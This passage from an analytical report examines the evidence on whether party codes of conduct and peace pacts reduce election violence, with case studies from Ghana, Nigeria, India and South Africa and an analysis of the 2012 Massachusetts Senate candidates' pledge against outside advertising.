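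The earlier study compared recent elections in Bangladesh, Honduras, Malawi, Moldova and Thailand, which had similar risks of violence beforehand but different amounts of it. USIP's *Keeping Elections Peaceful Ahead of the Crisis* reports that, of eight tools, good policing and good election administration reduced violence the most. Peace messaging, youth programmes and consultations between parties and voters had small or unclear effects.

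With only five countries, almost any national difference could explain the result. Claes and von Borzyskowski (2018), in *What Works in Preventing Election Violence*, therefore compared towns within Kenya and Liberia during the 2017 elections. Their local partners interviewed about 2,100 teachers, religious leaders, drivers and other local people in 300 places, chosen more or less at random from a larger pool at risk of violence. They held interviews before the first vote and again after the runoff in Liberia and the repeat election in Kenya. In Kenya, 37 per cent reported election violence in their area, compared with 8 per cent in Liberia.

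In both Liberia and Kenya, people reported less violence where the police had adequate resources and talked with residents, and where election officials performed well. Kenyan police were still the leading source of violence overall. Youth programmes and voter education were associated with less violence in Liberia but not in Kenya. Election monitoring improved some attitudes but was not associated with less violence. The same people described both the prevention work and the violence, so someone who generally trusted the police may have described both more favourably.

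Liberia's parties had a code in 2017, which the UN had helped create, but this research design could hardly have measured its effect. A national code applies in every town at once, so there are no towns without it for comparison. Researchers could instead compare places where local party branches had and hadn't signed, or where activists had and hadn't heard of the code.

The findings on peace messaging bear indirectly on codes. About 93 per cent of respondents in each country had noticed peace messages, but places with more of them had no less violence. Claes and von Borzyskowski suspect that the messages often don't reach the people most likely to fight. A televised signing ceremony could easily have the same weakness if the leaders' promises don't reach their more violent supporters.

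This seems to conflict with the lower state violence that Birch and Muchlinski found. One possible explanation is that pacts and mediation influence leaders, who can restrain the police and their own party, while messages to the public do very little. That would be encouraging for codes, but nobody has tested it. The two studies also cover different elections and measure violence differently.

Liberia also had a different, stricter "code of conduct" that required appointed officials to resign two or three years before running for president. Many Liberians thought the ruling party was using it to limit competition. The election commission rejected 24 applicants under the code, then reinstated 22 of them because the Supreme Court did not consider their breaches serious enough. Enforcement had already raised tensions, which is a risk for any code that one side thinks its rivals wrote.

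### What election specialists believed

The best-known negative assessment of voluntary codes comes from an opinion survey. *Electoral Malpractice Primer* (Birch and Carlson, 2012) reports the answers of 64 specialists whom the consulting firm Creative Associates International surveyed in September 2011. The firm approached academics who had published on electoral fraud or manipulation in the previous ten years, and people who worked in election administration, observation or assistance. Of the 107 who received the questionnaire by email, 53 returned it, and another 11 replies came through a network of election experts.

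Creative Associates International's *Expert Survey on Electoral Fraud, Crimes and Manipulation* asked respondents to score the effectiveness of ten remedies in the region they knew best, from 0 (not effective) to 5 (extremely effective). Voluntary codes for parties scored lowest, with an average of 1.62. International election assistance was second lowest at 2.12, and reform of the bodies that run elections scored highest at 3.47.

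The rankings varied by the region experts covered. Codes ranked last on their own only among experts on Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union, and among those who covered several regions. Experts on Africa and the Middle East gave codes 2.06, the same score as international assistance. Experts on Asia gave them 2.22, slightly above judicial reform at 2.11. These groups were small, as Birch and Carlson warn, so one or two people could have changed the order.

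The question also went far beyond violence. It covered electoral fraud, crimes and manipulation of every kind, and respondents mostly blamed incumbent politicians. A code between parties does little to stop an official from altering the count or striking opposition supporters off the register. An expert could therefore reasonably give codes a low score and still think they reduce fighting between rival supporters. The questionnaire also didn't separate codes with an active monitor from codes that parties sign and then ignore.

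Such a ranking shows what experienced people expect, which is useful when better evidence is scarce. The respondents had probably seen codes fail, but they couldn't know how the same elections would have gone without a code. International assistance ranked second-lowest in the survey, yet six years later Birch and Muchlinski found that two forms of it were associated with less violence. The two studies measured different things, so this finding doesn't refute the experts, but it is a reason not to treat a low score as proof that a remedy fails.

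### What the reviews conclude

The International Republican Institute (IRI), a US organisation that runs democracy programmes abroad, spent two years reviewing research on preventing electoral violence, mainly in Africa. Its *Six Approaches to Preventing and Mitigating Electoral Violence* (2021) concludes that there are few systematic studies of pacts and that researchers are generally sceptical of voluntary codes. In *Electoral Violence Mitigation Toolkit*, a longer account of the review, Sharma (2022) writes that codes are common, but that nobody has systematically evaluated their effectiveness, either individually or comparatively, and that most of the evidence is anecdotal.

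Sharma cites only the 2011 survey to support the general scepticism. Readers who find the survey and both IRI publications may count three negative assessments of codes, but the IRI reviews add little evidence of their own against them. IRI's favourable examples are no stronger as evidence. IRI supported a peace accord in Nigeria and credits the accord with contributing to a peaceful transfer of power in 2015, but it offers no comparison that could separate the accord's effect from other causes.

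Sharma advises organisers to make promises specific, arrange continuous monitoring and ensure that breaking the promises at least damages a party's reputation. Sharma also advises them to concentrate on politicians who, like the players in an assurance game, would use violence if they expected it from others but would otherwise prefer peace. This advice is sensible and resembles what game theory would suggest, but it comes largely from theory and from research on other kinds of pledge, including environmental ones.

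Researchers have studied other election programmes far more than party codes of conduct. Gonzalez Parrao, Yavuz and colleagues (2023), in *Promoting political competition through elections in low- and middle-income countries*, mapped 194 studies found in searches that ended in January 2022. The most common subject was informing and mobilising voters, followed by quotas for elected positions.

No study published since 2022 appears to isolate the effect of party codes or pacts. *Impact of Election Support Interventions to Prevent Violent Political Instability* (Idris, 2024), a review for the British government, again finds the best results for policing and election administration, and reports that rigorous assessments are still limited.

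### Committees where parties keep meeting

The reviews are more positive about standing committees in which parties meet regularly, often with the election authority. IRI says these seem effective, and Sharma calls them an important part of codes and pacts. They let rivals hold each other to account, share information and settle disputes before supporters start fighting. A committee could also tell false alarms from real breaches, like the judge in the poster example.

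Some research supports this view. In their survey of earlier work, Birch and Muchlinski cite a study of southern African elections by Opitz, Fjelde and Höglund, who found less violence where election authorities brought other participants together to discuss problems and build trust. They also cite Fischer, who found benefits from peace councils in Ghana and from a committee of parties in Sierra Leone.

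Most of this evidence comes from case studies, and IRI acknowledges that no rigorous study has tested whether contact between rival groups reduces electoral violence specifically. The direction of causation is also uncertain. Parties on reasonable terms find it easier to keep meeting, so a committee that has met monthly for years could be a cause of peace or a sign of it. Case records may help distinguish the two by showing whether a committee kept meeting and settling complaints after relations between the parties soured.

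## Party codes in Ghana, Nigeria, India and South Africa

Ghana's party leaders met every month for years under codes they had largely written themselves, which makes the country a good case for studying the effects of regular contact between rivals. Nigeria's presidential candidates promised each other peace in front of a committee of respected elders. India's election authority enforces a code that has no statute of its own. In South Africa, every party must sign a code before it can compete, and the courts enforce it.

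### Ghana: monthly meetings and party militias

The New Patriotic Party (NPP) and the National Democratic Congress (NDC) dominate Ghanaian politics, and power has passed between them several times since 1992. The Electoral Commission drafted the first code in 2000 because competition between the two parties had become intense (Aning and Edu-Afful 2013, *Regulating the Behaviour of Politicians and Political Parties*). The parties revised it for each of the next three elections. They promised not to seize ballot boxes, break up each other's rallies, insult opponents along ethnic or religious lines, abuse the advantages of holding office, or use thugs to frighten voters.

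From 2003 the Institute of Economic Affairs, a think tank in Accra, ran a programme that brought the leaders of the parliamentary parties together once a month and gave their parties some money. In a case study of the programme for the guide by Monney and colleagues, the political scientist Ransford Gyampo writes that before it began, a party official who talked to an opponent aroused suspicion. A consultant drafted a code for the 2012 election, and the leaders settled the text at a weekend retreat at least a year before the vote.

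Smaller parties had less reason to feel that the codes were theirs. MyJoyOnline reported that two of them boycotted the 2008 launch because the institute had involved them in writing the code but left them out of its events with presidential candidates. One of them said it would obey the code anyway.

A 13-member National Enforcement Body, which included members from all the parties, monitored the 2012 code. Regional bodies sent it monthly reports, and it could name offenders publicly or alert the security agencies. Leaders also had to face each other at the monthly meeting, where their peers rebuked some of them. The body's strongest measures were to reprimand a party and demand a promise not to repeat the offence. Aning and Edu-Afful thought these measures too mild to deter anyone.

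Leaders of governing parties broke the code by campaigning with state vehicles and other public resources. They had done so in every election since 1992, and the enforcement body couldn't stop them. The violence came from lower down in the parties, at least officially. During voter registration in 2012, party toughs known as "machomen" beat and harassed voters and election officials. Thugs also beat up an NPP parliamentary candidate, Ursula Owusu. Suspicion fell on members of the ruling NDC, but the police had arrested nobody by the time Aning and Edu-Afful wrote. They add that many party activists didn't know the code's rules or penalties.

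It is hard to say whether the codes did any good, partly because the people best placed to judge had helped to run them. Gyampo's *The 2008 Political Parties' Code of Conduct in Ghana* (2008) called that year's code a toothless bulldog, no different from its predecessors despite its new enforcement bodies. But the study appeared in November, a month before the vote, so it couldn't cover polling day or the count. In January 2009, by contrast, the chairman of the national enforcement body, Fred Deegbe, said that the election had produced the fewest violent incidents so far, mainly because the parties had kept to the code (Ghana Business News, *Two bodies say election 2008 recorded less breaches of law*, 2009). The NDC had won the presidency by less than half a percentage point and the NPP had handed over power, so his claim isn't absurd, although he was assessing his own work.

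In 2017 Gyampo gave a much more favourable assessment, writing that the 2012 code, with its regional and national enforcement bodies, had done more for Ghana's peace than earlier codes. Yet the 2008 code also had enforcement bodies, and he had thought they made no difference. He may have seen them improve since. He had also coordinated the institute's programme, and the University of Ghana lists the preparation of the party code among the programme's results.

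A report on the 2008 election recommended the stronger remedy of making the code legally binding and having the Electoral Commission penalise parties that break it (ACE Project, *Recommendation 1 (Legal Framework) Ghana 2008*). Ghana's legislators didn't adopt this recommendation, but in 2019 they outlawed party militias. Both main parties had links to groups of young men, usually called vigilantes, who provided security for their own side and attacked the other. After violence disrupted a by-election in Accra that January, parliament passed an Act under which anyone who takes part in such a group faces 10 to 15 years in prison.

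The president also asked the two parties to negotiate. The National Peace Council, a state mediation body, moderated the talks. Citi Newsroom dates them from April 2019 to June 2020 and describes them as "tortuous and difficult". In February 2020 the NDC refused to sign the resulting code, which it considered premature, according to 3News (2020). It signed later, as Graphic Online's *NDC signs peace document* reports. Both parties promised to disband their vigilante groups, not to own or hire any others, and to help the authorities get rid of such groups.

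The first serious test came on 25 October 2020, six weeks before the election, when a "health walk" in Accra's Odododiodio constituency ended in rioting and gunfire between supporters of the two parties. Fifteen people were reported injured. The committee monitoring the code held an emergency meeting, and Citi Newsroom (2020) published its conclusions in full. The committee reminded the parties of what they had signed, asked the two local candidates to talk to each other, and urged the police to prosecute, but announced no penalty for either party.

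The vote in December went fairly well. The European Union's election observation mission rated the conduct of voting positively in 95 per cent of the 329 polling stations it observed. It described the violence as isolated and gave some credit to local peace initiatives. But it found that state resources were still helping the governing party's campaign, that vigilante groups remained a major threat, and that some people blamed political interference for the weak enforcement of the 2019 Act. The NDC had no confidence in the Electoral Commission, whose members the president appoints. It rejected the result, challenged it in the Supreme Court and lost.

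The mission attributes part of the problem to a "winner takes all" system, in which the government controls appointments to important state institutions. This raises the value of winning, which makes a breach more tempting. IDEG, a Ghanaian governance institute, makes a similar diagnosis in *PEPP 2020 CONCEPT NOTE Presidential Elections Peace Pact 2020* (2023). It blames vigilantes on both sides and police who failed to act against them, and argues that only a constitutional amendment could deal with the underlying cause.

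In July 2024 the parties again signed a code against vigilantism and election violence. This time the monitoring commission included the police and the Electoral Commission as well as the parties. Radio Univers (2024) reported that representatives of both main parties admitted at the ceremony that their youth wings had sometimes used violence in past elections. A peace pact followed in the last weeks of the campaign, and The Round Table credits it with improving the atmosphere. On the eve of the vote both parties held large rallies close to each other in Accra without trouble. The NPP's candidate lost and, according to International IDEA's *General election, 7 December 2024*, quickly conceded to ease tensions.

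Some supporters, however, were violent. *Electoral Violence Cases Recorded on the 2024 Elections* (2024), compiled by the research centre CDD-Ghana with other observers, lists six deaths, 46 injured people and 24 attacks on property or public facilities. CDD-Ghana adds these up to 76 "separate incidents", but a single clash could injure several people. In October, for instance, nine people were hurt when NPP and NDC supporters quarrelled over the routes of their campaign walks, much as they had in 2020.

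Many of the worst cases happened after voting ended, at the centres where officials add up the results. In Ablekuma North, alleged NDC supporters broke into a centre, tore up the result sheets and threw them out of the window. In Damongo, a stray bullet killed a man during the count. Other attacks came after the outcome was clear, so they couldn't have affected it. Intruders in NDC shirts took 24 air conditioners from a Forestry Commission depot, chanting that their government was now in power.

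CDD-Ghana concluded that neither the 2019 Act nor the Peace Council's roadmap had any positive effect on electoral violence. A list of incidents can't establish that they had no benefit, but the parties clearly did not keep their promise to eradicate organised violence.

By mid-December the authorities had arrested 132 suspects, though CDD-Ghana noted that prosecutors had completed few such cases after earlier elections. CDD-Ghana was still calling for justice in August 2026, according to Ghanaian Times' *CDD demands justice for victims of 2024 election violence* (2026). The same month, The Ghanaian Chronicle's *Vigilantism* (2026) reported the National Security Coordinator's warning that informal youth mobilisation had grown into organised groups capable of threatening elections. Albert Kan-Dapaah, a former security minister, said in Graphic Online's *Cut off the demand* (2026) that bans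 alone won't end the groups while politicians still want their services.

Ghana's parties have kept negotiating codes through three changes of government, which is an achievement in itself. But this lasting contact between leaders seems to have had much less effect on the young men who do the fighting, or on the politicians who find them useful.

### Nigeria: a promise to accept defeat

When Nigeria's presidential candidates signed the Abuja Accord in January 2015, they promised to accept the official result and to prevent violence by their supporters. A losing candidate can personally accept the result with a telephone call, but preventing violence depends on millions of people, many of whom answer to local politicians rather than to a presidential candidate.

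Both promises mattered because more than 800 people had died in protests after Muhammadu Buhari lost the 2011 election. Buhari believed he had lost three elections because of fraud, and he said he wouldn't accept another defeat. In 2015 he ran against the sitting president, Goodluck Jonathan, whose People's Democratic Party (PDP) had governed since 1999.

Sébastien Brack describes the accord in another case study for the guide by Monney and colleagues. One of Jonathan's own advisers did most of the preparation, and Buhari, who trusted neither Jonathan nor the election courts, suspected a ploy to make him concede a fourth time. Kofi Annan, the former UN secretary-general, persuaded Buhari by arguing that the accord would limit the president's room for manoeuvre as much as Buhari's. This is the basic logic of a restraint pledge.

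The monitor was the National Peace Committee, a group of elder statesmen, religious leaders and traditional rulers led by Abdulsalami Abubakar, a former military head of state. It could speak to candidates privately or criticise them publicly, but it couldn't fine or disqualify anyone. The organisers tried to make a breach embarrassing by having the candidates sign on live television, in front of foreign ambassadors. Sharma says that politicians in at least four states signed local versions, and that the committee kept repeating the accord's main points during the campaign.

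Jonathan kept his promise. On 31 March, before the election commission had declared a winner, he telephoned Buhari to concede. He had an excuse to dispute the result, because earlier that day Godsday Orubebe, a former minister acting for Jonathan's party, had held up the national count on live television, accusing the commission's chairman of bias.

The record on violence was worse. Nigeria's National Human Rights Commission had counted 58 deaths in election violence by mid-February, six weeks before the vote. On polling day the terrorist group Boko Haram killed 41 people at voting centres. Boko Haram, which regarded elections as un-Islamic, had not signed the agreement, so those deaths weren't a breach by any signatory. They do show that an agreement between candidates can do little about an armed group outside it.

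Like IRI, Brack gives the accord some credit for the peaceful handover, the first in Nigeria from one civilian party to another. He has worked for the Kofi Annan Foundation, which helped bring about the accord, but he also gives two other explanations. The election commission's leaders had an unusual reputation for independence, so most people accepted their figures. And Jonathan seems to have realised quickly that he had lost broad support. He was about 2.5 million votes behind, and new electronic card readers had made it harder to invent votes for him. Foreign governments were also pressing both men to accept the result.

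The accord may still have helped. Jonathan had already promised in public to accept defeat, so conceding made him look honourable rather than weak. We can't tell from the election whether the accord would have restrained Buhari, the candidate whose refusal to concede people feared most, because he won and never had to keep his promise.

Later elections make it harder to give the accord most of the credit. Before the 2019 vote, the candidates signed two more accords under the same committee. Atiku Abubakar of the PDP lost to Buhari, rejected the result and challenged it in court without success. European Union observers estimated that election violence killed about 150 people. If a signed promise had been enough to make Jonathan concede, it should have had more effect on Atiku. But Atiku did take his complaint to court rather than to the streets, which is a large part of what the peace committee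 wanted.

By 2020 Nigeria had two bodies running separate peace accords. As Sharma explains, the Independent National Electoral Commission had the legal authority to enforce an accord but little influence over politicians, while the National Peace Committee had moral authority but no means of enforcement. They worked together for the first time before that year's elections for governor in Edo and Ondo states, where three television channels broadcast the signing ceremonies live.

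A partner of IRI then surveyed people in both states:

| | Edo | Ondo |
|---|---|---|
| Knew of the committee's intervention | 82% | 48% |
| Thought violence would have marred the election without it | 73% | 79% |
| Wanted to keep peace accords for future elections | 87% | 88% |

The first row is encouraging, because breaking a pledge can hardly damage a politician's reputation if nobody has heard of the pledge. The second row records guesses, so it is weak evidence that the accords worked. In Ondo, the share of respondents who credited the committee with preventing violence was much larger than the share who knew about its work. Perhaps the interviewers asked only people who had heard of the committee whether it had prevented violence. Otherwise, many respondents were crediting a committee they had just learned about from the interviewer.

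The candidates again signed two accords for the 2023 presidential election, the second three days before the vote. On the day of the second signing, gunmen killed a candidate for the Senate in Enugu state, although it isn't clear that a rival party was involved. The election commission had promised to publish results from polling stations online as they came in, but it published those for the presidential race late. Atiku and Peter Obi, the two main losing candidates, both rejected the result and lost in court. In the elections for governor three weeks later, observers reported that thugs had attacked voters in several states. In Lagos some of them targeted people they took to be Igbo, Obi's ethnic group, despite the promise to campaign without appeals to ethnicity.

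### India: a code without a statute

India's Model Code of Conduct also began as an agreement between parties. Officials in the state of Kerala worked out a set of rules with the parties for a state election in 1960, and the Election Commission of India circulated the idea nationally for the 1962 general election. In 1979, after consulting the parties, the Commission added a section on governments running for re-election.

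Parties and candidates promise not to appeal to caste or religious feeling for votes, not to stir up hatred between communities, and not to criticise opponents' private lives. Ministers promise not to mix official visits with campaigning. Once the Commission announces the election dates, they also may not announce new projects or grants. Rivals would find that last rule very hard to enforce on each other, since only the governing party can break it.

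For its first thirty years the code depended largely on goodwill. T. N. Seshan, who became chief election commissioner in 1990, made parties fear it. He had no new statute, but he broadly interpreted Article 324 of the constitution, which gives the Commission the "superintendence, direction and control" of elections. The Commission can postpone a vote or have officials transferred, so a governing party that ignored him risked real inconvenience.

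A constitutional body therefore monitors India's code, though the code isn't law. The Commission can publicly censure politicians or bar them from campaigning for a day or more. Under its rules on election symbols, it can also suspend or withdraw a party's official recognition, but it has been very reluctant to do so against a major party. Some breaches of the code are also crimes, and the Commission can ask the police to pursue them.

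In 2013 a parliamentary committee recommended giving the code statutory force. The Commission resisted because an election takes about 45 days and court cases usually take longer. A politician banned by the Commission loses campaign time immediately, but one facing prosecution may win the election and spend years in office before a judge rules.

The weakness of this arrangement is that it depends heavily on the Commission's willingness to act against powerful people. In April 2024 Prime Minister Narendra Modi told a rally in Rajasthan that the opposition Congress party would give the country's wealth to "infiltrators" and people with more children, which many listeners took to mean Muslims. Congress complained that he had broken the rule against appeals to religious feeling. The Commission sent a notice to the president of Modi's Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), not to Modi. It sent a similar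 notice to the president of Congress about the BJP's complaints against Rahul Gandhi. On 22 May, after five of the seven rounds of voting, it told both parties to restrain their leading campaigners.

The Commission acted faster against other politicians and penalised them individually. It barred Randeep Surjewala of Congress and K. Chandrashekar Rao, an opposition leader in Telangana, from campaigning for 48 hours each over remarks about opponents. Critics saw a double standard, but it wasn't simply partisan, because the Commission also barred a BJP candidate in West Bengal, Abhijit Gangopadhyay, for 24 hours. The pattern fits reluctance to confront the most senior leaders at least as well as favouritism towards one party. Either would be a serious fault in a monitor, since a prime minister's speech reaches far more people than a local candidate's.

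In its defense, the Commission said that parties and candidates had filed about 200 complaints in the first month of the 2024 campaign and that it had acted on 169 of them. It said it had acted on 51 of 59 complaints from Congress and 38 of 51 from the BJP, so the opposition did slightly better by this measure. But the measure gives a complaint about an illegal poster the same weight as one about a speech by the prime minister, and it counts a warning as action.

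The way commissioners are appointed also strengthened the complaints. Under a December 2023 law, they are selected by the prime minister, a minister chosen by the prime minister, and the leader of the opposition, which gives the government two of the three votes. Even a fair decision in the government's favour will look suspicious to a party that was outvoted on the appointments.

### South Africa: a code that courts enforce

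Legislators can also make a promise legally binding, as some have recently done with AI companies' safety policies. South Africa's Electoral Code of Conduct is part of the Electoral Act of 1998, and parties must sign it before contesting an election. The code bans violence, intimidation, bribery, carrying weapons at political events, and making false or defamatory allegations about opponents.

The Act also requires a party to instruct its officials, candidates, members and supporters to obey the code, and to take all reasonable steps to make sure they do. A complainant can therefore argue that a party did too little to prevent an attack by its followers, without proving that a leader ordered it.

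On paper, South Africa's code has by far the strongest enforcement of those described here. The Electoral Commission monitors compliance, and rival parties watch each other and bring complaints. Minor disputes can go to mediation or to committees in which the parties meet. Serious ones can go to the Electoral Court, which can warn a party, fine it up to 200,000 rand, take its deposit, ban it from advertising or holding meetings, or cancel its registration. The court can also disqualify a candidate or cancel votes. Some breaches also carry prison sentences.

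A dispute over a text message shows how these powers work. In March 2014, South Africa's Public Protector, an official watchdog, reported that President Jacob Zuma had unduly benefited from public spending on his private home at Nkandla. The next day the opposition Democratic Alliance (DA) texted more than a million voters in Gauteng province, saying the report showed how Zuma "stole your money" to build the house.

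Zuma's party, the African National Congress (ANC), argued that this was false because the report hadn't found him guilty of theft. A High Court judge dismissed the complaint. On the eve of the vote in May, the Electoral Court reversed that decision and ordered the DA to retract. The DA appealed to the Constitutional Court, where a majority ruled in its favour in January 2015. Several of those judges reasoned that the ban covered only false statements of fact, and that the message was an opinion about what the report meant. The dissenting judges thought voters would read it as a factual claim.

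The courts were independent enough to rule against the governing party, and the DA obeyed the procedure throughout. But three courts reached three decisions over ten months, the last one eight months after the election, so the Indian commission's worry about slow judges was reasonable. The case also shows why many codes leave political speech to voluntary promises. A court that can punish a party for what it tells voters needs time to decide carefully what counts as a lie.

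South Africa has continued to hold competitive elections under the code, and the ANC accepted the loss of its majority in 2024. Political killings have also continued, especially in KwaZulu-Natal. A provincial inquiry, the Moerane Commission, reported in 2018 that many of them arose from competition for council seats and public contracts, often within a single party. A code designed to restrain rival parties does little to prevent killings within a party.

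### How the parties broke their promises

In Ghana and Nigeria, leaders usually kept the promises they could keep personally, and their followers broke the rest. This can benefit a leader when supporters frighten voters in a close constituency, because the leader can condemn violence in general terms while the monitor has no evidence that anyone gave an order. Other leaders are sincere but lack control over their supporters, and the two situations are hard for outsiders to tell apart. The best available test is whether the party later hands over suspects, expels them or finds them jobs when it wins. In Ghana, the EU mission reported an allegation that the security forces had recruited members of vigilante groups linked to the governing party.

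The breaches and alleged breaches in India and South Africa are different. Senior politicians or party headquarters act openly, then dispute what the rule means. Campaigning with state resources in Ghana is similar. These breaches are easier to trace but often harder to punish, because the offender can argue about the wording or has power over the monitor's future.

Game theory predicts more breaches as the last chance for retaliation approaches, and Ghana's worst incidents clustered around polling day and the count, when tearing up a result sheet may help a party more than months of campaigning. But part of this cluster may reflect better monitoring, since CDD-Ghana brought in 20 extra volunteers for election day. Theft from government depots after the result was known also had nothing to do with winning. Rulings on breaches can also come late. The Electoral Court ruled on the DA's message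 the day before South Africans voted, and most Indians had already voted when the Commission rebuked the parties.

Losing or weaker parties regularly accuse the monitor of bias, and the accusation alone proves little. Orubebe made this accusation against a widely respected Nigerian chairman. But Ghana's opposition could point to a president who appointed every member of the Electoral Commission, and India's to a selection committee on which the government had a majority. The same authority often runs the election and polices the code, which makes the problem worse. A party that thinks the authority has miscounted its votes won't accept that authority's ruling on its supporters' conduct.

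Legal authority doesn't remove this difficulty. In Kenya, where the 2013 code was law, Monney and colleagues record complaints that the election commission was too lenient with the main parties. In Nepal in 2008, officials worried that enforcing the code against a party that might soon be in power would hurt their own prospects. A monitor with only moral authority controls no licences, votes or prison terms for anyone to fight over, and it can speak within hours. But shame doesn't deter everyone, which is presumably why Nigeria tried combining legal and moral authority.

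Four countries are too few to show which kind of code works best. They differ in the strength of their courts, the wealth of their parties and their history of violence, among other things, so we can't attribute South Africa's record to its statute or blame Ghana's failures on the lack of one. All four are also countries where people kept writing codes and recording what happened, so the sample leaves out places where parties signed a code once, ignored it and never mentioned it again, and places where nobody felt the need for one. The cases show that a losing president has honoured such a promise and that armed supporters have ignored one, but not how often either happens. They also don't support a firmer estimate of what codes achieve than the thin cross-country evidence allows.

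## A pledge with a built-in penalty: the 2012 Massachusetts Senate race

The committees that monitored voluntary codes in Ghana and Nigeria could embarrass offenders but couldn't fine them. In January 2012, Scott Brown, the sitting Republican US senator from Massachusetts, and Elizabeth Warren, his Democratic challenger, signed what they called the People's Pledge. Each promised to pay a penalty whenever an outside group advertised on their side.

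Outside advertising had grown quickly since 2010, when US courts ruled that groups independent of the candidates could raise and spend unlimited money on elections. Some of these groups are political committees known as super PACs, and others are non-profits that don't have to name their donors. Party officials estimated that groups had spent about $3 million on ads against Brown and more than $1.6 million against Warren before the pledge (Bierman, 2012, *Warren, Brown's pledge on third-party ads holds*).

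Neither candidate could promise that the ads would stop, because the groups had signed nothing and election law restricts how far candidates may coordinate with them. Party leaders in Ghana and Nigeria had a similar problem with their violent supporters. Brown and Warren instead promised to pay a penalty themselves, which was within their control.

### What a $100,000 advertisement would cost

The political blog Blue Mass Group published the text of the pledge. If an outside group ran a television, radio or online ad that supported one candidate or attacked the other, the candidate who benefited had to give half the ad's cost to a charity of the opponent's choice. The payment was due three days after the campaign learned the ad's cost and who had bought it. Party committees counted as outside groups. Brown and Warren told the groups in a joint letter that "your spending will damage the candidate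 you intend to help".

If a group that supports Brown buys $100,000 of television ads attacking Warren, Brown must give $50,000 to a charity that Warren picks. His side gains $100,000 of advertising and loses $50,000 of campaign money, so on a simple count it is still $50,000 ahead. In game theory, the expected penalty must exceed the gain from a breach to deter it, so a penalty of half the ads' cost looks too low. Sitaraman, a law professor who was Warren's policy director when the campaigns drafted the pledge, acknowledges this weakness in *Contracting Around Citizens United* and notes that a penalty of 100 per cent would remove it.

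But the simple count ignores differences in how useful advertising money is. An outside group doesn't know the campaign's plans, so its ads may not fit the campaign's message. If a dollar of outside advertising is worth only 60 cents of the campaign's own, the $100,000 ad is worth $60,000 to Brown and leaves him just $10,000 ahead. Campaign money is also harder to replace. Under the limits for 2013 and 2014, an individual could give a candidate up to $2,600 per election, so Brown would have needed at least 20 donors to make up the $50,000, while one rich supporter could have paid for the whole ad. He would also have faced several days of news stories about the ad.

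The group could also spend its money on direct mail, recorded phone calls or getting supporters to the polls, none of which the pledge covered. If a dollar of direct mail is worth 55 cents of campaign advertising, then $100,000 of mail helps Brown by $55,000 and he pays no penalty. The penalty only had to make television ads a worse buy than these alternatives, so it gave groups a reason to switch tactics rather than stay out of the race.

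The candidates did not need a judge or committee to find violations. Television stations keep public records of who buys political ads, and outside groups often announce their own campaigns and must report many larger purchases to the Federal Election Commission within 48 hours. Anyone could also calculate the penalty from the price of the ad. If AI developers made a similar deposit, the penalty could not be calculated this way, because a skipped safety test has no published price.

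### Why the candidates paid

The first test came in early March 2012, when a small super PAC called the Coalition of Americans for Political Equality ran online ads for Brown. He asked it to stop and paid the penalty. Sitaraman gives the penalty as $327 and Bierman reports a cheque for $1,000, so Brown may have paid more than he owed. His campaign then ran a radio ad taking credit for the pledge.

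Later that month the American Petroleum Institute, which lobbies for the oil industry, ran ads that supported Brown's position on oil taxes. His campaign argued that the pledge didn't cover ads about issues. Sitaraman thinks this was probably a misreading, and that Brown's boasting about the pledge had made it harder for him to refuse to pay. Within days Brown agreed to pay $34,545 and to treat such ads as covered by the pledge in future.

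After the candidates signed the pledge, outside groups bought no television ads in the race, according to *Group's study backs pact that limited outside political spending* (Miller, 2013). In August a bankers' super PAC talked of opposing Warren, but stayed out after she wrote to it about the pledge. American Crossroads, a super PAC that the Republican strategist Karl Rove helped to found, told donors it planned television ads in Massachusetts but ran none. Warren won in November.

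Sitaraman describes the pledge as a self-enforcing private contract. Going to court would have been almost pointless, because a judge would probably have ruled after the election. By then the winner would have had no reason to sue, and the loser would have wanted the result overturned, which a court was very unlikely to do over an unpaid donation. The candidates paid because refusing would have given their opponent an easy attack. A candidate who breaks such a pledge may lose votes within months, whereas a firm that cheats on a business contract usually loses future customers.

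This partly makes up for the weakness of retaliation near the end of a campaign. Voters and journalists are most attentive then, so Sitaraman expects a late breach to do more damage than an early one that people have time to forget. Late advertising time is also scarce and expensive. He thinks a candidate who is losing badly might still break the pledge, but the 2012 race didn't test this because it stayed close for months.

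The race also never tested whether a candidate would pay a large penalty. Brown paid about $35,500 in a race in which the candidates spent about $82 million. If a group had spent $5 million on ads for him, he would have owed $2.5 million, and Sitaraman concedes that a candidate would probably refuse to pay a penalty that threatened to bankrupt him. A hostile group could deliberately create such a debt by running a *sham ad*, which appears to support a candidate but harms him. Sitaraman's example is an ad thanking Brown for voting against equal pay for women, which would have lost him votes and made him owe a penalty.

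Something similar had happened in Arizona in 2008, where the state gave candidates extra public money when outside groups helped their opponents. *The People's Pledge Gimmick* (Wachob, 2015) describes how a gay rights organisation sent an email "supporting" a socially conservative candidate in order to anger that candidate's voters, and the opponent received extra funding as a result. Brown and Warren had promised to work together against sham ads but hadn't said who would decide which ads were shams.

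### The comparison with Ohio, Virginia and Wisconsin

Common Cause, a group that campaigns for limits on political money, compared the race with three other competitive Senate races of 2012 that had no pledge. The Valley Advocate, a Massachusetts newspaper, gives its figures for each state:

| | Massachusetts | Ohio | Virginia | Wisconsin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Outside groups' share of all spending** | 9% | 47% | 62% | 64% |
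| **Money from undisclosed donors** | $3.3m | $14.1m | $19.8m | $13.6m |

Television advertising was also less hostile. Common Cause's *A Plea for A Pledge* reports that 36 per cent of the ads in Massachusetts were negative, against an average of 84 per cent in the other three states.

The 9 per cent looks so low partly because Brown and Warren raised record sums themselves. If they had spent half as much, the $8 million that outside groups spent in Massachusetts would have been about 16 per cent of the total. But outside groups also spent far less there in dollars than in the other states, where they spent an average of $45 million per state.

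The figures for negative ads are harder to interpret. In the other three states, 97 per cent of outside groups' ads were negative, so a pledge that removes those ads lowers the negative share even if the candidates' own ads don't change. If outside groups there bought 57 per cent of the ads, matching their average share of spending, about two thirds of the candidates' own ads must have been negative. Removing outside ads would then have lowered the figure from 84 to about 67 per cent, and something else must explain the rest of the fall to 36. Brown and Warren may have attacked each other less because no outside group was provoking them. They may also have had their own reasons to stay positive, since Brown was presenting himself as a moderate and Warren was introducing herself to voters.

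Four races are too few to separate these explanations, and Common Cause, which chose the comparison, was using it to press for another pledge in 2013. Massachusetts provides better evidence. Groups on both sides had spent millions on ads there before January, many of them regarded the race as a priority, and outside spending rose elsewhere as the election approached. Without the pledge, outside groups would almost certainly have continued to run television ads. The pledge was kept, and it was probably effective against the tactic it covered. The evidence doesn't support as strong a conclusion for most party codes.

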